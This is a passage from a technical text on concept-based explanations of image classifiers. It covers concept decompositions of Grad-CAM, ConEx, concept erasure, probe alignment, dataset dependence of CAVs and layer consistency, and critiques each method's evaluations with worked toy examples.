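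| Dog, using (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Carpet | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both add up to 2.3, and adding the rows of either one at each position gives the Grad-CAM map. Yet the dog concept lowers the score of its own class in the first and supplies most of it in the second, even though the network and the image are the same. The division depends on the concept vectors, so an error or an arbitrary choice in learning them directly affects the explanation of a single prediction.

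Zhou, Sun and colleagues used raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare their explanations with those of other methods, and report that theirs were easier to interpret. Such ratings cannot show which of two exact decompositions is better.

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats each filter as a concept instead of using learned vectors. It runs LRP for one prediction, lets relevance pass through only one chosen filter of a layer, and continues down to the pixels. In toy image 1, the fur filter receives (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), the muzzle filter (0, 0.5, 0, 0) and the carpet filter (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4). These maps also add up to the Grad-CAM map, but the division is unique here because the filters are given.

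Working out what a filter stands for requires the dataset. The method collects the images in which the filter was most relevant to a prediction, which can differ from the images that activate it most. A person then names the filter from these examples or leaves it unnamed. This has the same difficulties as interpreting a filter from its top images, and a concept that the layer spreads over 16 filters appears as 16 separate maps.

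### ConEx

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) replace the human labels with labels generated by other models. A language model, GPT-4o, lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. A segmentation model then masks each attribute it finds in the class's images. They discard concepts that appear in fewer than 15 per cent of a class's images or fail a test of how well they cover the object, which leaves 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

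For each concept, Elisha and colleagues compute the difference in means between 100 image segments that show it and 100 that show other concepts, then pool the difference to one weight per channel. This vector is the part of their method that is learned over a dataset.

The rest happens for one image:

1. Project the patch vectors onto the concept vector, set negative values to zero and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. This map shows where the concept is.
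2. At each position, add up the LRP relevance of the channels that have positive weights in the concept vector, multiplied by those weights.
3. Multiply the two maps, so that a position counts only if the concept is there and the class score drew on it.
4. Blank out the concept's region in the photograph, measure how far the predicted probability falls, and use that fall as the concept's weight in a combined map.

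With the toy vectors (1, 1, −2) for "dog" and (0, 0, 1) for "carpet", the third step gives the maps (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4), which together account for 1.8 of the 2.3 score. The missing 0.5 is the fur filter's response to the shaggy carpet at position 3. The first map excludes it because there is no dog at that position, and the second map excludes it because the carpet vector gives fur no weight. Unlike the decomposition of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the multiplication can omit part of the score without showing a remainder.

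Elisha and colleagues evaluate the combined maps by insertion and deletion. Insertion reveals the pixels of an image in order of importance and records how quickly the predicted probability rises. Deletion removes them in the same order, so a lower score is better. They also put three other attribution methods in the place of LRP. One is SHAP, which estimates contributions by averaging over many combinations of features, and another is IIA, which accumulates gradients over several layers. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the scores were:

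| Attribution method | Insertion, alone | Insertion, with concepts | Deletion, alone | Deletion, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.5 | 57.0 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.9 | 58.7 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
| IIA | 58.4 | 59.0 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| LRP | not listed | 59.2 | not listed | 8.3 |

Adding the concepts helps every attribution method and removes most of the difference between them. The insertion scores of SHAP and IIA differ by 11 points without concepts and by 2 points with them. Much of the result must therefore come from the maps of where the class's attributes are and from the weights in the fourth step, and little from the choice of attribution method.

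The attributes describe the object, so if the list for "dog" contains fur, ears and muzzle but not carpet, the explanation omits the toy network's reliance on carpet. Elisha and colleagues count the exclusion of spurious correlations as a strength. It would be one if the network ignored those correlations, and the good deletion scores suggest that these networks do rely mainly on the objects in ImageNet photographs. But if a network depends on the background, the exclusion would hide that dependence from users, who need to know about it.

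The results are more modest on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with known parts. Elisha and colleagues compare the importance a method assigns to each part with the drop in the class score when that part is removed. ConEx scores 0.64 and Grad-CAM 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 means no relation. These scores correspond to average rank correlations of only 0.28 and 0.12. ConEx scores highest of the six methods tested, but its ranking of a bird's parts often differs from their ranking by actual effect.

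Elisha and colleagues also evaluate the concept vectors by the average cosine between each vector and new segments that show its concept. In three convolutional networks, the average was 0.68 for vectors from segments and 0.59 for vectors from whole images. The improvement makes sense, since a segment leaves out most of the background. But the measure includes no segments without the concept, so a vector can score well even if it also responds to other things. In the toy layer, the vector (1, 1, 1) responds more strongly to shaggy carpet than to dogs, yet its cosine with each dog patch is 0.58, compared with 0.41 for the correct detector (1, 1, −2).

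In one study, 58 participants saw a highlighted concept and tried to choose the matching one from five candidates. They were right 72 per cent of the time with ConEx, against 58 and 34 per cent with two methods that find concepts by clustering or decomposing activations. Participants could select up to three candidates, so the chance level may be well above 20 per cent. The comparison shows that people recognise ConEx's concepts more easily, but it does not test whether the network used them.

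### Erasing a concept from the representation

Blanking out a region removes everything in it, not only the concept. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) instead erases concepts from the network's internal representation. It looks for the smallest sets of concepts whose erasure changes the output. Such a set is necessary for the prediction as long as the other concepts stay in place. The paper also looks for the smallest sets that are sufficient for the prediction, meaning that the output stays the same when all other concepts are erased.

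One of its erasure methods moves the representation to the most similar point that is at right angles to the vectors of the erased concepts. This can give the wrong result whether those vectors are the directions that read the concepts (decoding) or the ones that write them (encoding). In the living-room example, the patch vector (5, 2) contains 3 units of dog and 2 of carpet, and its score, fur + 2 × carpet, is 9. Removing only the dog gives (2, 2) and a score of 6. The nearest point at right angles to the dog's decoding direction (1, −1) is (3.5, 3.5), where the score rises to 10.5. The nearest point at right angles to its encoding direction (1, 0) is (0, 2), where the score falls to 4 because the fur response that came from the carpet is also removed. An accurate erasure needs the decoding direction to measure the dog and the encoding direction to subtract it.

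## Whether a recovered direction means what its label says

Erasing "dog" from a network, or measuring how a class score depends on it, is useful only if the direction labelled "dog" really is about dogs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call this property concept alignment: the degree to which a direction captures the intended concept and not something that tends to go with it. Researchers usually judge it by the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network. The reasoning is that:

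- the probe separates new images with the concept from new images without it;
- only the concept could separate them;
- so the direction represents the concept.

A probe's accuracy is easy to check. With 100 test images of each kind, a probe that gets 60 per cent right is almost certainly doing better than guessing. Showing that only the concept could separate the images is much harder. Suppose that 80 per cent of dog photographs and 20 per cent of other photographs show a carpet. A probe that detects only carpet will classify 80 per cent of the test images correctly.

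### A probe trained on false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how far something other than the concept can do the job. They started from the 148 ResNet50 probes described earlier, one for each kind of object that Broden labels in at least 150 images and that covers at least 1 per cent of the image area. For each object, they:

1. took the probe trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without it;
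2. ran it on more images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted;
3. trained a second probe to separate these false positives from the 50 images without the object in step 1;
4. tested both probes on 100 new images with the object and 100 without it.

The second probe was trained without any images labelled with the object, yet its average accuracy was 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the first. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the second probe was 24 points above chance, against 31 for the first.

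The two directions for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62. Ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which appear together in many photographs, had a cosine of 0.44. The most similar pair of different objects, countertops and toilets, had a cosine of 0.54.

The cosine is weaker evidence than the accuracy because the procedure itself raises it. The false positives are images that score highly along the first direction, so a direction learned from them will tend to point the same way. Both probes also use the same 50 negative images. To see how much this can matter, take two directions computed as differences of means, and let all three sets of images be random draws from the same collection. If the averages of the two positive sets deviate by e₁ and e₂ from the collection's average, and the average of the negative set by e₀, the directions are e₁ − e₀ and e₂ − e₀. In a space with many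 dimensions, the three deviations are nearly at right angles and about equally long, so the cosine is roughly

|e₀|² / (2|e₀|²) = 0.5.

Two meaningless directions can therefore have a cosine not far below 0.62. The probes in the experiment were logistic regressions, so 0.5 is only a rough guide. A better baseline would be a probe trained on 50 random images without the object and the same negatives. That probe would perform at chance when tested on the object, so the 74 per cent is more convincing than the cosine.

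### What the false positives contain

The second probe may still have learned from images of the object. Broden's labels are incomplete, and images with missing labels are especially likely to be selected as false positives. If 5 per cent of the images without a "car" label do show a car, and the first probe is right 81 per cent of the time both for images that show a car and for those that don't, then 18 per cent of its apparent false positives show a car. About 9 of the second probe's 50 examples would then be real ones.

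Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues do not test this directly. Their closest answer is to remove the second direction from the first. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

v − (v·v_fp) v_fp,

where v_fp is the direction learned from false positives. They then generate images that strongly activate each direction. For "car", the original direction produces vegetation and stretches of road along with car-like shapes, and the corrected one shows much less of this background. If the false positives had mostly been unlabelled cars, the subtraction should have removed the car instead. This is reasonable evidence for that example, but a person looking through the false positives and discarding the mislabelled ones would settle the matter for all 148 objects.

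The false positives may instead share real features of the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. Sky fits this definition for buildings and roads fit it for cars, and both appear in the paper's examples of false positives. The false positives for "dog", however, suggest that the probe detects features of living animals, which every dog has. If the probe learned "animal", its concept is too broad, and adding cats to the negative images would help correct it. The 74 per cent combines both kinds of error, so it does not measure how much probes rely on backgrounds.

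### Three measures of alignment

Hard accuracy measures how well a probe detects a concept when the background gives no clue to it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use the masks to replace the backgrounds of the test images with random images that do not contain the concept. A probe that recognises horses by the pasture behind them should fail when the pasture is replaced with a beach.

A low hard accuracy can have other causes. Cut-out objects have unnatural edges, which may disturb the network's activations. The new backgrounds could also lower every score by a similar amount. The probe would then classify every image as having no horse, giving an accuracy of 50 per cent, even if it still ranked every image with a horse above every image without one. Measuring the ranking as well would reveal this.

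The segmentation score measures whether a probe responds in the right place. A linear probe's score for an image is a sum over channels and positions, so it can be divided exactly among the positions. If the layer has Z positions and the probe has the constant b, the share of position p is

φ(p) = b/Z + v₁(p)a₁(p) + … + v_K(p)a_K(p).

The weights v_k(p) may differ between positions if the probe uses flattened activations. The segmentation score is the fraction of the sum of φ's positive values that lies inside the concept's mask, averaged over images.

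In image 1 of the toy layer, the weights (1, 1, 0) with b = 0 give the map (1, 1, 1, 0). Two thirds of the response lies on the dog, so the score is 2/3. The muzzle filter alone gives (0, 1, 0, 0) and a perfect score of 1, although it covers only half the dog. Unlike IoU, this score does not penalise missed areas. It also needs a baseline, because a map that is equally bright everywhere scores the fraction of the image that the concept covers.

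The map φ can also reveal cues that the most strongly activating photographs would probably not. For "building", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found probes that responded strongly in an upper corner of the image. They suspect that this helps tell whether a photograph was taken outdoors, since the sky is usually there. A plain sky detector would respond to the whole sky, so they suggest that the network also encodes position, using the zeros that convolutional layers add around the edge of an image.

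Augmentation robustness measures how much a direction's response changes when the image changes but the concept stays. The changes are flipping the image horizontally, removing its colour, adding noise and replacing its background. If one of them moves the activations by Δ, and v has length 1, the robustness is

R = 1 − average of |v·Δ| / |Δ|.

The robustness score is 1 if the activations change only at right angles to the direction. But almost any direction in a large space is nearly at right angles to a given change. With the 100,352 activations of this layer, a random direction would score about 0.997, higher than any of the trained probes with separate weights for each position. Robustness is therefore informative only for directions that also detect the concept.

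### Which directions score best

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction from 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, and repeated the experiment five times. Each method has a version with separate weights for each position and a pooled version that ignores position.

| Method | Weights | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
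|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | per position | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Classifier | pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means | per position | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Difference of means | pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Trained on masks | per position | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Trained on masks | pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
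| Average of classifier and mask directions | per position | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Average of classifier and mask directions | pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The best hard accuracy is only about 11 points above guessing. Ranking the methods by accuracy on ordinary images would have given a very different order, with the mask-trained directions last.

Pooling, which ignores position, improves nearly every figure in the table. Flattened probes have to learn a concept separately at each position and can more easily fit the training images by chance. The exception is the segmentation score of the mask-trained directions, which is slightly lower with pooling, though the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Pooling is almost guaranteed to help with horizontal flips, because a flip mostly moves the responses to new positions without changing their sums.

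Training on masks helps because it evaluates the response at every position, so a response to the road beside a car counts as an error even if the road is a good clue that the photograph contains a car. But a mask can't rule out a correlate that lies on the object. For "car", the mask-trained directions responded mainly to shiny metal, while the classifiers responded more to wheels, roads and vegetation. Mask-trained directions may classify images poorly partly because the score for an image adds up all positions, so a small object contributes little. Averaging the mask-trained and classifier directions keeps the classifier's accuracy and some of the benefit of the masks.

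The difference of means has the lowest hard accuracy, and more training images do not improve it. If 99 of 100 dogs lie on carpets, one dog on grass hardly moves the average, whereas a classifier can change its weights to get that dog right. These measures mostly test how well a direction reads a concept, so they are not a fair test of how well the difference of means estimates the direction that writes it. But it may also be flawed for that use, because the pooled difference-of-means directions for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.36, compared with 0.07 for pooled classifiers, which suggests that they contain a good deal of shared background.

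The directions still capture part of what their labels mean. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took photographs of dogs and measured how a small step along the "dog" direction affected each of ResNet50's 1,000 classes. The step raised the predicted probability about 70 per cent of the time for dog breeds, compared with close to 50 per cent for most other classes. All the methods showed this pattern, so they had found something that the network associates with dogs in particular.

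### The images that define a concept

Researchers usually measure a probe's accuracy on test images from the same collection as its training images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined the effect of changing the collection. They looked for concepts in a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, once with the ADE20k images from Broden and once with the Pascal images.

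One study fitted CAVs for 32 concepts labelled in both ADE20k and Pascal, using each dataset separately. The probes worked well in both, with an average AUC (the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it) of 92 per cent for ADE20k and 88 per cent for Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine of only about 0.08 (the paper gives both 0.078 and 0.087). The highest of five randomly chosen examples was 0.27, for "ceiling", and the cosine for "rock" was slightly negative.

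The two "rock" directions may still detect the same thing. The toy weights showed that directions can be far apart and still pick out the same images, and CAVs can differ considerably when only the random images change. The cosine between two CAVs trained on separate halves of ADE20k would give a baseline. A more direct test would be to use the ADE20k direction to find rocks in Pascal photographs, and vice versa.

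The results for single filters are easier to interpret, because nothing is fitted. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to name 123 filters, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and about half received very different names (60 in the main text, 69 in the appendix). For example, filter 257 was named "tent" with ADE20k, with an IoU of 0.04, and "bus" with Pascal, with an IoU of 0.28. Filters that detect both things explain few of these cases, since only 7 of the 69 filters passed the 0.04 threshold for both names.

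Part of the difference comes from what the photographs show. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using concept images that resemble the network's training images. To check the resemblance, they retrain the network's last layer on the concept images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network gave the same prediction as the original for 75.7 per cent of the ADE20k images and 63.7 per cent of the Pascal images, so ADE20k is the better match for this network, though not a close one.

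The choice of negative images can change a concept's meaning even within one collection. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet50 to detect melanoma and fitted CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random skin images as negatives, the probes were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, they were 60 to 75 per cent accurate.

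In the better probes, signs with opposite meanings often had the most similar directions. The direction for regular vascular structures had a positive cosine with only one other direction, the one for irregular vascular structures (0.11). Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the shared negative images and conclude that the directions do not represent their labels. Both sets of positive images show blood vessels and the negative images do not, so a probe can do well on either task by detecting vessels. Training probes to separate regular from irregular vessels would require using each set as the negatives for the other.

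The TCAV scores did not reveal this problem. The scores for many signs agreed across layers, and the irregular signs raised the melanoma score, as a doctor would expect. This happened even with the CAVs from random negatives, some of which were hardly better than guessing. So a plausible explanation is poor evidence that the direction behind it means what its label says.

### Concepts that occur together

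To study related concepts in a controlled setting, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a collection of computer-generated images, each containing four coloured, textured shapes. They trained the same small network on three versions. In the first, colours and shapes were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were.

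The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs rose across the versions as the two concepts became more closely linked. The CAVs showed no positive association when the concepts were independent, and a small one when only triangles could be red. When the concepts always occurred together, the similarity was almost as high as that between repeated CAVs for the same concept. Nicolson and colleagues call such directions entangled.

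Entanglement affected TCAV scores. When only triangles could be red, the concept "red" had a high score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that class. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, many of which would have been green or blue, so it did not need red to recognise the class. Nicolson and colleagues infer that the network probably did not use red and that the high score came from the entangled CAV.

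This is likely but not certain, because a network can be perfectly accurate without colour and still give a shape a higher score when it is red. The experiment also changed two things at once, since the network was trained with red only on triangles and the concept images for the "red" CAV were all red triangles. Fitting a new CAV to red shapes of every kind, in the same network, would show whether the entanglement was in the network or only in the concept images.

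The directions for mutually exclusive concepts had negative cosines with each other. Nicolson and colleagues interpret this as a property of the network, in which the "red" direction also means "not green" and "not blue". But negative cosines can arise even if the network gives each colour a separate axis. Suppose the network encodes red, green and blue as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Random images contain all three equally, so their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting this average from red gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and subtracting it from green gives (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). The cosine between these two directions is −0.5.

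For n equally common colours, the same calculation gives a cosine of −1/(n − 1), or −0.2 for six. This fits what Nicolson and colleagues observed, that the negative cosines were weaker in a version with six colours. The "red" direction does respond negatively to green, but the comparison with random images may be the cause.

### Dependence on layer and position

Researchers often fit a concept in one layer and describe the result as a fact about the network. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether the directions for one concept in two layers can be equivalent. They call them consistent if adding one in the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the other in the later layer. If f is the part of the network between the two layers, this requires

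f(a + u) = f(a) + v

for all activations a, with fixed vectors u and v. They prove that this is possible only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats itself with period u. An ordinary ReLU already breaks the rule. Adding 1 to a value of 2 raises ReLU's output by 1, but adding 1 to a value of −2 leaves it at 0.

In ResNet-50, the CAVs for "striped" in different layers matched each other better than random directions did, but not perfectly. Even a vector fitted to match the CAV from the earlier layer left some error. This definition of a match is stricter than most uses of a concept require, because two probes in different layers could agree on every photograph and still not meet it.

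TCAV scores from different layers can disagree on whether a concept raises or lowers the class score. Nicolson and colleagues measured this agreement for each pair of a concept and a class, giving 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if they split three to one and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 96 pairs in an ImageNet network, but 23 per cent of the pairs in Elements and 14 per cent of those in ImageNet scored 0.5 or less.

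Probes for the same concept gave conflicting results in different layers even when they were highly accurate. In Elements, probes for shapes were over 93 per cent accurate in every layer tested, yet "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in one late layer but not in earlier ones, although the probes were over 96 per cent accurate throughout. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues likewise found that the "dog" direction had no special effect on the dog breeds in several late layers.

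The same label may capture different things in different layers. When Nicolson and colleagues generated images to activate the "car" direction, earlier layers produced box-like shapes and later ones produced recognisable sections of cars. They recommend fitting a concept in several layers. If the results differ between layers, a researcher has no good reason to report only the most convenient one.

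Flattened CAVs can also depend on position. To see this, Nicolson and colleagues compute the length of the CAV's list of weights at each position:

√(v₁(p)² + … + v_K(p)²).

Positions where the CAV's weight vector has a length near zero have almost no influence on the TCAV score. When all the concept images had stripes on the left, the weights were concentrated on the left. Even when stripes filled the whole image, the weights of a single CAV were uneven across positions. This pattern changed with the choice of random images and disappeared only in the average of 30 CAVs.

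Measuring a concept's position can be useful. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the same concepts on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. The network had learned that position mattered, and a pooled direction could not have shown this.

### Three ways to fail and their controls

A direction can fail to represent its concept because the layer does not contain the concept or encodes it in a form that no single direction captures, or because the probe learned something correlated with the concept instead. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues group the first two causes because both usually lead to low accuracy. A probe with a curved decision boundary can distinguish them.

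| Failure | Linear probe on ordinary images | Control | Result if this is the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the layer | usually close to guessing | non-linear probe, with enough images | still close to guessing |
| Concept not encoded along one direction | low | the same non-linear probe | much more accurate |
| Correlate learned | high | test images in which the concept and correlate occur separately | accuracy falls |

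Low accuracy may also result from too few training images, as with many of Net2Vec's rare concepts. In experiments by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, classifiers kept improving as the number of positive training images rose from 10 to 250. Researchers should therefore check whether accuracy has levelled off as images are added before concluding that a concept is absent.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest the stricter standard that concepts meant to explain a class should be easier to detect than the class itself. For concepts in Broden, the median average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is, was 7.6 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to detect than bathrooms. This makes the explanation less plausible but does not rule it out, because a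 network could recognise bathrooms reliably by combining several weak clues.

A non-linear probe, such as the concept regions of Crabbé and van der Schaar, can group tigers and zebras together even when they lie on opposite sides of a layer's space. Its success shows that the layer contains the information needed to group them, but not that the network ever does so, because a flexible probe may combine the two groups itself. One baseline trains the probe on shuffled labels to measure how much it can achieve by memorising. Another trains it on a copy of the network with random weights to measure how much it can read from the image without anything the network learned. This second baseline applies the idea behind the randomisation tests of heatmaps to probes.

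A probe can also be accurate for a concept the layer doesn't represent, if the layer represents something closely correlated with it. If a layer represented carpets but not dogs, a linear probe for "dog" would still do well on the photographs described at the start of this section. Testing the probe on dogs without carpets and carpets without dogs would show that it relies on carpets. To find out whether the layer also represents dogs, the researcher would have to train a new probe on images in which carpets are equally common with and without dogs. If that probe does no better than guessing, the layer doesn't represent dogs.

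Where such photographs are scarce, researchers can instead paste objects onto new backgrounds, or cover the object and check that the response falls. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) gives an example from a concept bottleneck model in which covering the relevant parts of a bird raised the scores for several of the affected concepts. This is a single picture, but it shows a problem that the model's overall concept accuracy of about 91 per cent did not reveal.
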